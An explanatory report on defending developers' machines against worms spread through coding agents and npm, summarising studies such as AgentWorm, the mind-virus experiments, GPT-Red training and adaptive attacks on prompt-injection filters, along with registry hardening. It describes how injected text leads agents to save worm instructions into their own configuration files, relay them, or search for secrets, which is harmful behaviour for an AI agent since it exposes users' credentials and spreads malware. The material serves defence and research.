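The most effective precaution is to run the coding agent in a separate environment that holds no reusable credentials and can't change the files that control later sessions. The operating system or another program enforces these limits, so they hold even when the agent follows an attacker's instructions. Warnings, filters and better-trained models make the agent less likely to follow those instructions, but attackers who study such defences have usually got past them. These defences also don't stop a package worm that starts from a hook.

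### Running the agent somewhere else

Ines could give the agent its own user account on her laptop. File permissions would then keep it out of her private files, and it couldn't open her login keychain. A sandbox can restrict a program more tightly by limiting which folders it can change and which network addresses it can contact. Many developers already use containers, which give a program its own view of the disk but share the computer's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so malware inside it has fewer ways to break out and reach the laptop.

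Separation helps mainly at the third stage of the spread, when the worm looks for credentials. The worm may still arrive and run, but it finds only what Ines has put in the environment. If she uses a fresh virtual machine for each project, a worm in the calendar project also can't write to her date library or to her employer's billing code.

Limits on network access make it harder for the worm to fetch instructions or send out stolen data. But the agent still needs to reach its model provider, and usually a package registry and a code host. Shai-Hulud and the Nx malware posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, so a filter that allowed all GitHub traffic would not have stopped them. A useful rule has to specify the repository as well as the site.

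An isolated environment takes time to set up and adds friction to daily work. Tests may need a database or a private package that the environment lacks, and every exception Ines adds lets a worm reach more. If she shares her whole home folder with the virtual machine for convenience, a worm running there can reach the credentials she meant to keep out.

The work also has to leave the environment eventually. If a worm has written a hook into the project folder and Ines later opens that folder in an editor on her laptop, outside the environment, the hook may run with all her access. Some sandboxes may cover only the commands the model requests, and not hooks or tool servers that the agent's own program starts. Sandboxes can also have flaws that let malware escape, although none of the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 is known to have depended on one.

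### Isolation against AgentWorm

The best direct evidence for separation comes from *AgentWorm*, which repeated its attack with OpenClaw's built-in security controls switched on, using four of the paper's five models. One set of trials limited the agent to six read-only commands or disabled commands altogether. Another ran all of the agent's tools in a container that discarded its changes at the end of the session.

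| Control | Worm saved itself | Payload ran | Worm passed itself on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the payload but hardly affected the worm's spread, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool that the restriction didn't cover. The infected agents became what the paper calls "asymptomatic carriers", which do no visible damage but still infect others. The paper counted an attack as successful only if the payload ran, so the attack success rate was zero here too. An owner who chose a control by that rate alone would miss that the worm was still spreading.

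The sandbox worked because the worm needed to change a configuration file outside it. The researchers ran few trials, but the result follows from the design, since the worm couldn't change the real file whatever the model did. But a sandboxed agent might still pass a worm on. This test looked for further spread in a new chat, whereas Zha and Wang's agents relayed their worm without saving it when they could still send messages. A sandbox therefore also needs limits on whom the agent can contact.

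A coding agent is harder to isolate this way because it has to make lasting changes to the project folder, which also contains many of its configuration files. A sandbox that lets the agent write anywhere in that folder would save a worm's instructions along with the legitimate work, so the sandbox has to treat configuration files differently from code.

Few OpenClaw users seem to have switched on the effective control. In April 2026, the researchers collected 104 public configuration files from GitHub. None of the 82 they could analyse enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Among 36 backups of configurations that people had actually run, 29 required callers to authenticate themselves, so their owners had thought about security. But authentication only controls who may talk to the agent, so it doesn't stop a worm that arrives in conversations the owner has already allowed.

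The survey covers only people who publish their settings, and some may run all of OpenClaw inside a container or virtual machine, which this setting wouldn't show. That would protect the rest of the computer, but the worm could still stay in the agent's configuration file if the file persisted there.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

A sandbox is of limited use if Ines copies her publishing token into it. A credential broker keeps the token outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests, so the worm can't steal it. The proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions works this way.

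The worm can still send requests through the broker, so the broker's rules matter as much as hiding the token. If the broker forwards every request, the worm has full use of the login while the agent is running. Accepting only changes to a side branch of the current repository limits that use and also blocks most of the fourth stage, in which the worm leaves copies for other people. Someone has to maintain these rules, and may be tempted to loosen them whenever a legitimate request fails.

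Hardware-bound keys solve part of the same problem. A security chip or a small USB device creates a private key and never releases it, so malware can't copy it. When a service asks for proof of identity, the device signs the request. Malware may still be able to request a signature, so some devices also require a touch. The touch proves that somebody is present, but Ines can't see which request she is approving unless the device or the service shows her.

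If a program does need a token, the token should be short-lived and cover a single repository. Early expiry stops a thief who waits to use the token, but ChainDrop used credentials as soon as it found them, so the narrow scope probably helps more. In the invented outbreak with a reproduction number of 3, the average infected account could change five packages or repositories. If tokens limited every account to one, and nothing else changed, the reproduction number would fall to 0.6 and the outbreak would die out. One developer can't achieve that for everyone, but she can stop her own laptop from infecting five projects.

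Publishing a package should require separate human confirmation, preferably on a device the agent can't control. This would stop a worm from releasing hundreds of packages while their owner slept. Confirmation takes a maintainer about a minute per release and rules out fully automatic publishing. A maintainer could still approve a release without knowing that the worm is already in the source code, so she needs to see what has changed since the previous version.

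### Refusing hooks from a new project

Ines can also stop a worm at the second stage by not letting an unfamiliar project run anything. She can open the calendar project without trusting it, or in an agent set to ignore the project's own hooks and tool servers, then read the files and decide which ones she needs.

Refusing to run a project's hooks causes little trouble for a developer who only wants to look at the project. It is more of a nuisance for a team that shares useful hooks, because somebody has to review each one and review it again when it changes. The refusal also has to cover every other setting that can start a program. Codex's separate review of hooks didn't stop Datadog Security Labs from getting code to run through a project's tool-server settings.

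Refusing hooks doesn't make the rest of the project safe. Malicious code may run when Ines installs the project's packages or runs its tests, another editor may have its own way of starting programs, and an agent can still obey written instructions. This is why refusing hooks ranks below separation, which limits the damage even after something has run.

### Protecting the configuration files

If the agent can't change its own configuration files, it's much harder for a worm to survive into the next session. Ines can make the files read-only and give ownership to an account the agent can't use. The agent may suggest a change, but she has to make it herself.

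The mind-virus study gives some idea of how much these files matter. Besides the shared software project, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a test in which agents exchanged messages in pairs. Each agent then lost its conversation, so only its saved files could carry the text to the next meeting. Some of these texts also included instructions for actions beyond copying, such as deleting files or installing a program.

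In 88% of the infections, the agent saved the text in the file that loads into its basic instructions every time it starts. Those agents infected their next partner 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved the text elsewhere, mostly because the latter didn't try to pass it on. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the agents chose where to save the text. A worm whose author expected that file to be locked might also spread better from other locations. Still, the results suggest that locking the automatically loaded file would deny a worm the most effective place to save its text.

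The lock has to apply to every program running under the agent's account, because a rule in the agent's editing tool wouldn't stop a script. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where their text-only worms failed to spread among the other posts. They got moderate spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash by adding an installation script. Once run, the script overwrote the agent's instruction file whether or not the model would have agreed to the change.

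Locking the files also stops the agent from recording useful lessons in them, which some developers rely on. And it doesn't protect against a colleague's infected machine. A malicious change to a shared configuration file can arrive with the next update from the repository, so the team has to review these files as carefully as code.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop a worm at any stage if the developer reads it and understands the command. Prompts are free to install, which may be why so many products depend on them. NVIDIA warns that people who see prompts repeatedly get used to approving them without looking. This is plausible, and the OpenClaw project's public bug reports contain some examples of what people do instead of reviewing requests.

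*AgentWorm* cites 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's approval system. One user, who said approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day, chose a weaker setting. In another case, choosing to always allow one harmless command also approved the program that runs commands in general, so the permission covered far more than the user intended. These reports show how a safeguard can fail without anybody deciding to remove it, but they come from people who had trouble, so they can't be used to estimate how often developers approve something malicious.

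Ines would do better with a few approval prompts, reserved for important actions. If a sandbox confines ordinary commands, she can let them run and save her attention for publishing a release, changing a configuration file or giving the environment more access. Each prompt should show what the action will do, because even an experienced programmer may not understand a long command.

### Endpoint detection

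Endpoint detection software monitors which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, then raises an alert or stops a program that looks malicious. It usually acts after the worm has started running, but it can still prevent later stages of the attack, and a quick alert shortens the time an infected machine has to infect others.

Detection works best on package worms, which run recognisable programs. The only signs of a prompt worm may be a changed text file and an agent using its normal tools. Legitimate tools can behave in similar ways, so an employer has to accept either false alarms or missed infections. Detection is a useful backup to separation, and it can also reveal a badly configured environment.

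### Warning the model

The simplest defence inside the model is to tell it what to refuse. *AgentWorm* tested three sets of written rules that OpenClaw users had published, with 180 trials of each. The weakest set urged general caution. The next also told the agent to treat web pages and messages as information, never as instructions. The strongest also banned the agent from changing its own configuration files because of instructions in outside content.

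The attack succeeded in 65% of trials without any rules. General caution reduced this to 55%, the rule about outside content to 53%, and the ban on configuration changes to 37%. The difference between 55% and 53% could easily be due to chance. Shared skills remained the most successful route and still worked half the time against the strongest rules. When the defence failed, the model had typically read the owner's rules and the worm's instructions from the same file and given them equal weight. It then followed whichever were more specific.

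Even if the strongest rules were reliable, they would help little because hardly anyone uses them. The researchers checked 393 personality files, the templates that OpenClaw users share for setting an agent's behaviour. The paper reports in one place that fewer than five had rules protecting the configuration, and in another that none did.

A warning worked far better in the mind-virus study. Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to the agent's instructions, explaining that some ideas can spread themselves through agents and that the agent should refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. In the paired meetings, the texts that called for an action stopped spreading. Many of the warned agents also persuaded their infected partners to remove the text.

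The researchers then looked for a text that would get past the warning. A model wrote variations over 15 generations, reading the full conversations to see why earlier attempts had failed. None of the more than 150 texts spread beyond a single agent, and the best one infected that agent only about 5% of the time.

The contrast with the 37% in *AgentWorm* probably has several causes. The mind-virus warning described the one request that every worm of this kind must contain, which is to be passed on, while the *AgentWorm* rules covered outside content and configuration changes in general. The AgentWorm attack could also arrive in a skill the agent had installed, which may look more legitimate than a request from a stranger. The models also differed, since the search against the warning used only Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody has tried the mind-virus warning against AgentWorm, though the test would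 be simple and useful.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that defenders currently have the advantage, because they can adjust the warning paragraph in response to a new attack. They also accept that a cleverer text might persuade the model to ignore its instructions. Their search was small and relied on a model that tended to write openly about spreading. The warning is aimed only at self-spreading ideas, so it may not help against an injection that steals a token and never asks to be copied.

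### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injections. It trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.3.

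OpenAI reports large gains. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One type of attack, discovered by GPT-Red's predecessor, could work 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In several tests of attacks through developer tools and web pages, OpenAI's latest models resist more than 97% of the time. OpenAI also checked that the model hadn't become safer merely by refusing legitimate work or becoming less capable.

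The last of those figures is the most relevant to coding agents, and it means that up to 3% of attacks may still succeed. If an agent met 30 different attacks, each with an independent 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 60% of the time. At 0.05%, that would fall to about 1.5%. Real attacks aren't independent, because a text that fails once will often fail again, but the calculation shows why even a low success rate matters for a program that reads strangers' text all day.

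OpenAI took these measurements on its own models, and the 0.05% comes from the attacker that helped train the model. OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human attackers in a copy of an earlier public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans in 13%. The result is evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 resists a determined person who has studied it.

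### When attackers adapt to the defence

A defence can do very well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail against an attack designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to make a model break its own rules. Attackers' reported success rates were originally near zero against most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

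In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed several texts, tried them on the defended model, and revised the most promising ones. The team also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants together succeeded on all of them.

Two of the defences relied on the wording around the untrusted text. One marked certain passages so that the model would treat them differently, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate was 2% for the standard attacks and 96% for the adaptive search.

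Filters, which are separate models that inspect text for signs of an attack before the agent acts on it, did little better. The adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate material. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because filters stop careless attackers. Their tests did not include the kind of reviewer Claude Code uses in auto mode, which judges the action the agent is about to take.

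Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, without trying to measure how much effort it would take, and gave their attackers generous computing budgets and feedback on each attempt. A worm's author has a harder task, because the same text has to work on many people's agents, usually without such feedback. But the author can test it privately on a popular agent with default settings, and an attack that works there may work against everyone who uses those settings.

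Their results also explain why the resistance from GPT-Red's training may last longer than that from earlier attempts. They argue that resistance gained by training against a fixed collection of attacks doesn't carry over to new ones, while training against attacks that somebody keeps optimising throughout can produce real resistance to attacks of that type. OpenAI's method is much closer to the second approach. But a developer shouldn't give an agent more access based on the published rates until outsiders with time and a good budget have attacked the resulting models.

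### Keeping instructions apart from data

A more ambitious approach is to change the agent's design so that untrusted text can't control what the agent does, even if it misleads a model. Some attempts keep everything in one model and train it to distinguish the request from the material to work on, so the separation exists only in the model's learned behaviour. StruQ, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, works this way, and their attack succeeded against it in every case they tried.

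A more secure design splits the work between two models, with an ordinary program between them. Suppose Ines asks for a label on every bug report about leap years. A planning model receives only her request and writes a fixed list of steps: fetch the reports, ask whether each one concerns leap years, and add the label if it does. A reading model is given the reports but has no tools, and the program accepts only "yes" or "no" from it. A malicious report can still cause itself to be mislabeled, but it can't add a step that reads a token or changes a file.

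This works well when a short, restricted answer is enough. Fixing a bug is harder, because the agent needs the details of the report and perhaps some of the code in it. If the reading model is allowed to return free text, that text can contain the attacker's instructions. Ines then has to read it herself, or the next model must have too little access to do much harm. None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* used this two-model design, so the paper's results aren't evidence against it.

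### Stopping stored text from coming back

Zha and Wang's RTW-A defence, published in May 2026, extends this idea over time. It aims to break their three-step sequence (saving untrusted text, reading it back and taking a high-risk action) wherever that inconveniences the user least. While the agent is running, it can't change the files that define its identity and policies. Other files carry a label if they contain outside text or anything the model wrote after reading outside text. The harness doesn't load a labelled file into the model while the agent can still take high-risk actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files that load automatically. An ordinary program may still check or compile the file, as long as it returns only a limited result such as an error code.

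Long-term memory has a separate check. The agent can propose a note, which first goes into a holding area that the model doesn't load. A program moves the note into memory only if it has an approved format, source and scope, carries little authority and expires within a set time. The program rejects free-form instructions for future sessions.

That leaves text the agent has to read for the first time, such as an email or a web page. The harness lets the agent read it but then marks the whole session as contaminated. The agent can still summarise and analyse, but the harness blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval until something outside the model clears the mark. The model can't clear it by declaring the text safe.

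Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. The proof is short because the rules cover both places the text can come from. If it comes back from a file, the harness blocks it from loading, and if it arrives from outside, the harness blocks the dangerous action that would follow. Building a system that meets the proof's assumptions is difficult. Every relevant read and action has to pass through the harness, files have to keep their labels when they move, and the system has to start clean. A coding agent that can run any command could copy files without going through the harness, unless the operating system also enforced the labels. A person can also let a worm through by approving a blocked action.

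In the researchers' tests, RTW-A blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. But they tested it on only one agent framework, against their own attacks, and published no measurements of delay or of tasks the agent could no longer finish. Both problems could be serious for a coding agent, because it reads strangers' text in nearly every session and has to run commands straight afterwards to fix a reported bug. Under strict rules, Ines would have to either approve many of those commands, which brings back the problem of habitual approval, or run them in an environment where they can do little harm.

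### An agent that mixes its authority

Lemmer-Webber objects to most of these measures on the grounds that an agent will combine whatever authority it receives. Permission settings can't distinguish a file the agent opens for Ines from one it opens for a stranger, because the agent has permission in both cases. In Zha and Wang's permission tests, only the setting that removed both file writing and messaging stopped the worm completely, and it also prevented legitimate work.

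Her objection holds within a single session, but each session can be given less access, and an agent can't use authority it doesn't have. Ines could use one session with no credentials or private files to read bug reports, and another to write code from a task description she wrote herself. If a stranger's text takes over the reading session, the stranger can do little more than make its summary misleading.

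Dividing the work into separate sessions makes agents less convenient, since a developer can't ask an agent to handle the whole queue of bug reports overnight. However the sessions are divided, there is still a risk because the coding session needs permission to change code, and any code it produces may eventually run on other people's machines. Developers mostly have to manage that risk as they always have, by reviewing changes properly.

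### Ines's laptop before and after

When Ines first opened the calendar project, her agent had the same access as she did. She could give the agent less access and still use it.

| Part of the set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | In her own account | In a separate virtual machine for each project |
| Files it can see | Everything she can open | The current project |
| Network | Any address | The model provider, a package registry and the current repository |
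| Code-host login | A token for all her repositories | A broker that accepts changes only to side branches of the current one |
| Publishing token | Stored on the laptop | None; she confirms each release on another device |
| Unfamiliar projects | She trusts the folder when asked | She opens them with hooks and project tool servers off |
| Agent configuration files | The agent can edit them | Read-only, and she reviews any change that arrives with an update |
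| Approval prompts | For most commands | For publishing, configuration changes and extra access |

With the new set-up, the calendar project's hook doesn't run when she opens the folder. If she then runs the project's tests and they contain the worm, the worm starts inside a virtual machine that holds no token and none of her other code. The broker doesn't send anything to another repository. When she has found the bug, she deletes the machine, including the worm's copy.

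Ines is more exposed when she works on the date library itself. Suppose one of the library's dependencies has an infected release. The worm can run in the library's own virtual machine and use the broker to change a side branch, because her agent needs that access. It can't publish the result or reach her employer's billing code. But if she merges the branch without noticing what has changed, the next release she confirms will carry the worm to Karim.

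## What can registries, code hosts and model providers do?

A package registry or code host can slow a package worm for millions of developers at once, because the worm has to publish its copies there. By the end of July 2026, npm had ended permanent publishing tokens, introduced human approval for releases, blocked most setup programs during installation and announced that it would scan packages before anyone could install them. ChainDrop still spread a week later, partly because it published from accounts and build systems that npm trusted. Model providers have less influence over these worms, because the worms don't need a model to copy themselves. But some providers make the coding agents that start the worms.

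### Changes since September 2025

GitHub, which runs npm, has listed most of its changes, and the blogger Robert compares them with those at PyPI and elsewhere. The last column matters because many people never turn on optional protections.

| Date | Service | Change | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | npm | New publishing tokens last 90 days at most | Yes |
| 9 December 2025 | npm | All permanent ("classic") tokens stop working | Yes |
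| February 2026 | npm | Waiting period before installing new versions | No |
| 22 May 2026 | npm | Staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves each release | No |
| June 2026 | npm | Important accounts can't publish for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | Yes |
| June 2026 | GitHub | Less trusted build jobs can't alter stored files that release jobs reuse, the route into TanStack | Yes |
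| 8 July 2026 | npm | Version 12 blocks packages' setup programs | Yes, after upgrading |
| July 2026 | GitHub | Dependabot, its update tool, waits three days before proposing a new version | Yes, except for security fixes |
| 22 July 2026 | PyPI | No new files in a release more than 14 days old | Yes |
| 28 July 2026 | npm | Malware scan before a package becomes available | Yes |
| 2 October 2026 | npm | Unused trusted-publishing set-ups expire after 48 hours | Yes |
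| About January 2027 | npm | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer publish directly | Planned |

PyPI had less to change because it has required all publishers to use a second factor since January 2024. Its 14-day rule stops an attacker from adding an infected file to an old release that people already trust.

### Tokens and second factors

A classic npm token could last indefinitely and be used to publish new versions of its owner's packages, so a worm that found one in a forgotten settings file could use it years later. New tokens last seven days unless the owner asks for longer, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). A developer who logs in from a laptop gets a session that expires within hours, and publishing normally requires a second proof of identity.

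An attacker can trick a maintainer into handing over the second proof too. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) reports that attackers took over chalk, a popular package, with a fake email that asked for the maintainer's password and one-time code. GitHub planned in 2025 to replace such codes with security keys, which won't work on a fake website.

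npm also still issues tokens that skip the second factor, so that build servers can publish without a person. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), a thief can no longer use one to create more tokens or add a maintainer to a package. Until the planned change in January 2027, though, a worm that steals one can still publish infected releases with it.

### Trusted publishing

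Trusted publishing removes the need to store a publishing token. As Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains, the maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file (the instructions for a build server) may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token that identifies it. npm checks the token and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

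PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023 and npm in July 2025, but many maintainers haven't adopted it. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* lists packages with hundreds of millions of weekly downloads that don't use it and still depend on one person's account.

Anyone who can start a workflow that the registry trusts can also publish packages. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches of the company's repositories, and npm accepted the releases. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* notes that the rules protecting the main branch didn't stop the attack because the attacker never changed that branch. Malicious versions of 32 packages appeared within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*.

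An optional setting could have prevented the npm snapshot-branch attacks. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains that a maintainer can require the workflow to run in a named release environment, then limit that environment to approved branches. Many people leave the environment field blank.

Staged publishing is a stronger check because a person has to approve each release. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends letting build servers submit releases for approval but not publish them directly. Under that setup, the attacker in the Red Hat case would have needed someone to approve 32 unexpected releases.

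Open-source organisations have disagreed about trusted publishing. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says that a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation recommends it. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, prefers that maintainers of critical packages publish from their own computers with a strong second factor, because this has fewer hidden steps and makes it clear who released a version. But a worm can reach a maintainer's computer through a coding agent. Staged publishing, which came after the foundation's advice, removes much of the conflict between the two approaches, because the build server can't release anything alone and the maintainer's computer doesn't have to hold a publishing token.

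### The flaw that exposed 1,500 packages

Until October 2026, npm could accept a stranger's repository as the maintainer's because it identified repositories by name instead of by the permanent number GitHub gives each one. Suppose Ines had set up trusted publishing for her date library, then renamed her GitHub account before using it. A stranger could have registered the old name, created a matching repository and workflow file, and published a new version of her library without stealing anything.

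The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if nobody had yet published from the original repository, because npm started checking the permanent number after the first release.

Bloom Security, the company that found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had just over a million downloads a month, an average of roughly 700 each. Keyv, one of the libraries ChainDrop infected, has about 127 million a week, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. Still, an obscure package can infect a machine that holds valuable credentials. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom caught a customer's AI agent trying to install one of the exposed packages. Nobody knows whether an attacker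 ever used the flaw.

Bloom reported the weakness on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce the fix until 2 October. The first release from a new set-up now ties that set-up to the repository's permanent number, and the set-up expires if that release doesn't happen within 48 hours. Help Net Security notes that GitHub hasn't said whether it secured older set-ups that maintainers had already published from. If The Hacker News is right about the condition, those older set-ups were never exposed. Bloom says npm's version of trusted publishing for GitLab, a rival code host, has the same weakness.

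### What a provenance signature proves

A provenance signature proves that a particular workflow built a package from a particular version of a repository's source code. A public log keeps the record, so an attacker can't quietly remove it later. This helps expose a release that an attacker uploads from another computer with a stolen token, because it won't have a record from the project's own build system.

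Provenance "attests to the build, not the code," as SC Media's columnist put it. It doesn't prove that the source code is safe or that its owner approved the release, so ChainDrop's infected packages could carry accurate signatures in August 2026.

A similar attack followed on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that somebody with access to a project's main branch changed its release workflow and, 14 minutes later, enabled it to publish unattended. The release carried valid provenance and stayed the latest version for nearly 36 minutes. The attacker's change is still visible in the public record, which helps investigators but could not protect anyone who had already run the package. CloudSEK, the security company that analysed the attack, recommends an alert whenever somebody changes what can start a release workflow.

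Bloom's test of the trusted-publishing flaw also produced a release with valid provenance, but the record listed the attacker's repository. A careful user could have noticed this by comparing that repository with the project's real address. The same comparison would not have exposed ChainDrop, because its records listed the right repositories.

### Setup programs and waiting periods

With npm 12, a package's setup program runs only if the developer's project has approved it. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), it also refuses packages from outside the registry unless the developer allows them. Robert notes that pnpm, a rival installer, had already blocked setup programs since January 2025, and that Go's standard tool never ran them. RubyGems can still run such programs when it installs a package.

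ChainDrop's packages and the infected Tensorlake release in October both used setup programs to start the worm. Both appeared after npm 12, so the attackers presumably expected many machines to still have older versions. The new default also doesn't stop malicious code that runs when a developer's own software loads the package, as in the AsyncAPI attack, or a worm that arrives in a cloned repository.

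A waiting period gives researchers time to find an infected release before most people install it. *pnpm 11.0* (Kochan) announced that pnpm would refuse versions less than a day old unless the user changed the setting. A day is often enough because registries remove most malicious versions within hours, according to *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* (mcollina).

In the invented outbreak with a reproduction number of 3, 40 new machines installed or opened each infected copy before it was removed. Suppose the worm spread only through packages and the registry removed every infected release within a day. If two thirds of those machines waited a day before installing new releases, about 13 would install each infected one and the reproduction number would fall to 1. If more waited, the outbreak would die out. A waiting period has no effect on copies in repositories,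 so stopping a worm that used both routes would require other controls as well.

Such defaults matter more as agents install more software. Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. The figure comes from Bloom's own measurements at dozens of organisations and doesn't include the packages' dependencies.

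Critics quoted by Socket say that an attacker can wait too. SANDWORM_MODE already did this on developers' machines. Such a delay hides a worm from anyone watching its behavior, but researchers can still find it by reading the code. Another worry is that nobody will discover the malware if everybody waits. One commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) answers that the people a wait protects "weren't reviewing updates anyway". That answer is mostly right, because security companies examine new releases whether or not users have installed them.

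The wait also delays fixes, which is the more serious drawback. pnpm and Dependabot both make exceptions for security fixes, but these help only if someone has identified the release as a fix.

### Scanning and removal

During the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages from npm and blocked uploads that contained known signs of the worm. Such blocking works well against exact copies but is less effective once other people can adapt the worm's source code, as they could from May 2026.

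npm now scans each new package before anyone can install it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says that this usually takes about five minutes, after which npm releases the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. If the scan catches a worm, nobody gets infected by that release.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but doubts that it will catch careful attackers. GitHub had said in April that it already scanned every version, but several worms got through. The scan also examines only the package, so it can't detect malicious settings in a repository. The Tensorlake release gives some support to these doubts, since it got onto npm despite resembling ChainDrop, which was then two months old.

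A registry can also look for unusual behaviour instead of malicious code. *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) reports a proposal by Nicholas Zakas, creator of the code-checking tool ESLint. He wants npm to respond to stolen publishing credentials as card companies respond to stolen credit cards, by questioning unusual activity such as releases from unfamiliar places. He also suggests allowing a package to add a setup program only in a major new version. Checks like these might have paused the 32 Red Hat releases. But some large projects publish many packages at once, so npm would have to learn what is normal for each account.

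### Cleaning up an infected machine

Revoking a stolen token is usually the first step after a theft, but the Tensorlake worm could respond by wiping the victim's home directory, the folder that holds their personal files and often their projects. According to Mishcon de Reya, this could happen only while the part of the malware that monitored stolen GitHub tokens was still active. The advice for victims is therefore to work in this order:

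1. Find every machine that ran the infected version, and treat all of them as compromised.
2. Isolate those machines and remove anything that would restart the malware, including hooks in agent configuration files.
3. From a clean machine, revoke and replace every credential that the malware could have reached.
4. Rebuild the infected machines from trusted copies before putting any new credentials on them.

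However, the attacker can keep using the stolen tokens during the first two steps. Switching off an infected machine should shorten the delay, since a program that isn't running can't delete anything. The owner can then revoke the tokens and connect the disk to a clean computer to recover files. Switching off the machine destroys evidence in its memory, and it won't help if a second infected machine is monitoring the same token.

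Since June 2026, a company has been able to revoke all of an employee's GitHub credentials at once. This saves time when the employee's machines are clean, but doing it too early could trigger a wipe on an infected machine, because the malware monitors the GitHub token. Freezing the employee's npm account would stop that account from publishing without revoking the token. npm already freezes important accounts after a suspicious change, so it could do the same during an outbreak.

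Official advice from the first outbreak did not anticipate malware that can delete files when credentials are replaced. On 23 September 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued the alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*. It told organisations to return to package versions from before 16 September, replace all developer credentials immediately, and require second factors that resist phishing. That was sensible for that month's worm, but a Tensorlake victim who replaced the credentials before stopping the malware could have lost everything in the home directory.

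### What model providers can do

A model provider sees requests from many customers, so it can notice a pattern that no single victim could. The Nx malware prompted agents on many machines to search for secrets, all within a few hours. A provider that recognised those instructions could have refused them and warned the account owners. Providers can also block known prompt injections, but attackers can reword them, and a strict block would hinder developers who ask an agent to help examine an infected file.

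Providers can also cancel stolen model keys once they know which ones are stolen. The Nx malware and the first Shai-Hulud posted stolen secrets in public repositories, where a provider could look for its own keys. ChainDrop encrypted what it posted, so the same search would find nothing. Cancelling a model key doesn't stop a package worm from spreading, because the worm needs only the victim's publishing token. Providers also can't cut off a worm that carries its own model.

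Model providers could do more by updating the coding agents they distribute. Monitoring and better training can't stop a hook, but an update can change what the agent does when a developer opens an unfamiliar repository. Claude Code and Codex already restrict some repository settings. Both could go further and require the developer's approval before running any program that a new repository is configured to start, as npm 12 does with setup programs.

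An agent could also check for secrets before it sends text to a model. GitGuardian sells an add-on that blocks prompts and tool requests containing detected credentials, but if a secret appears in a tool's output, the add-on only notifies the developer. It also wouldn't stop an agent from using a tool that is already logged in.

None of these changes would protect a developer who turns off the safeguards or opens the infected repository in an editor that starts the worm without an agent.

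### Who bears the cost?

Stricter defaults break existing workflows, and much of the extra work has fallen to package maintainers. When npm revoked its classic tokens in December 2025, many automatic releases stopped working. Gooding describes maintainers with dozens or hundreds of packages who had to replace tokens one repository at a time. npm released its command-line tool for managing the new tokens on the day the old ones stopped working, and some people had to log in every two hours to install private packages. npm soon extended the sessions to 12 hours.

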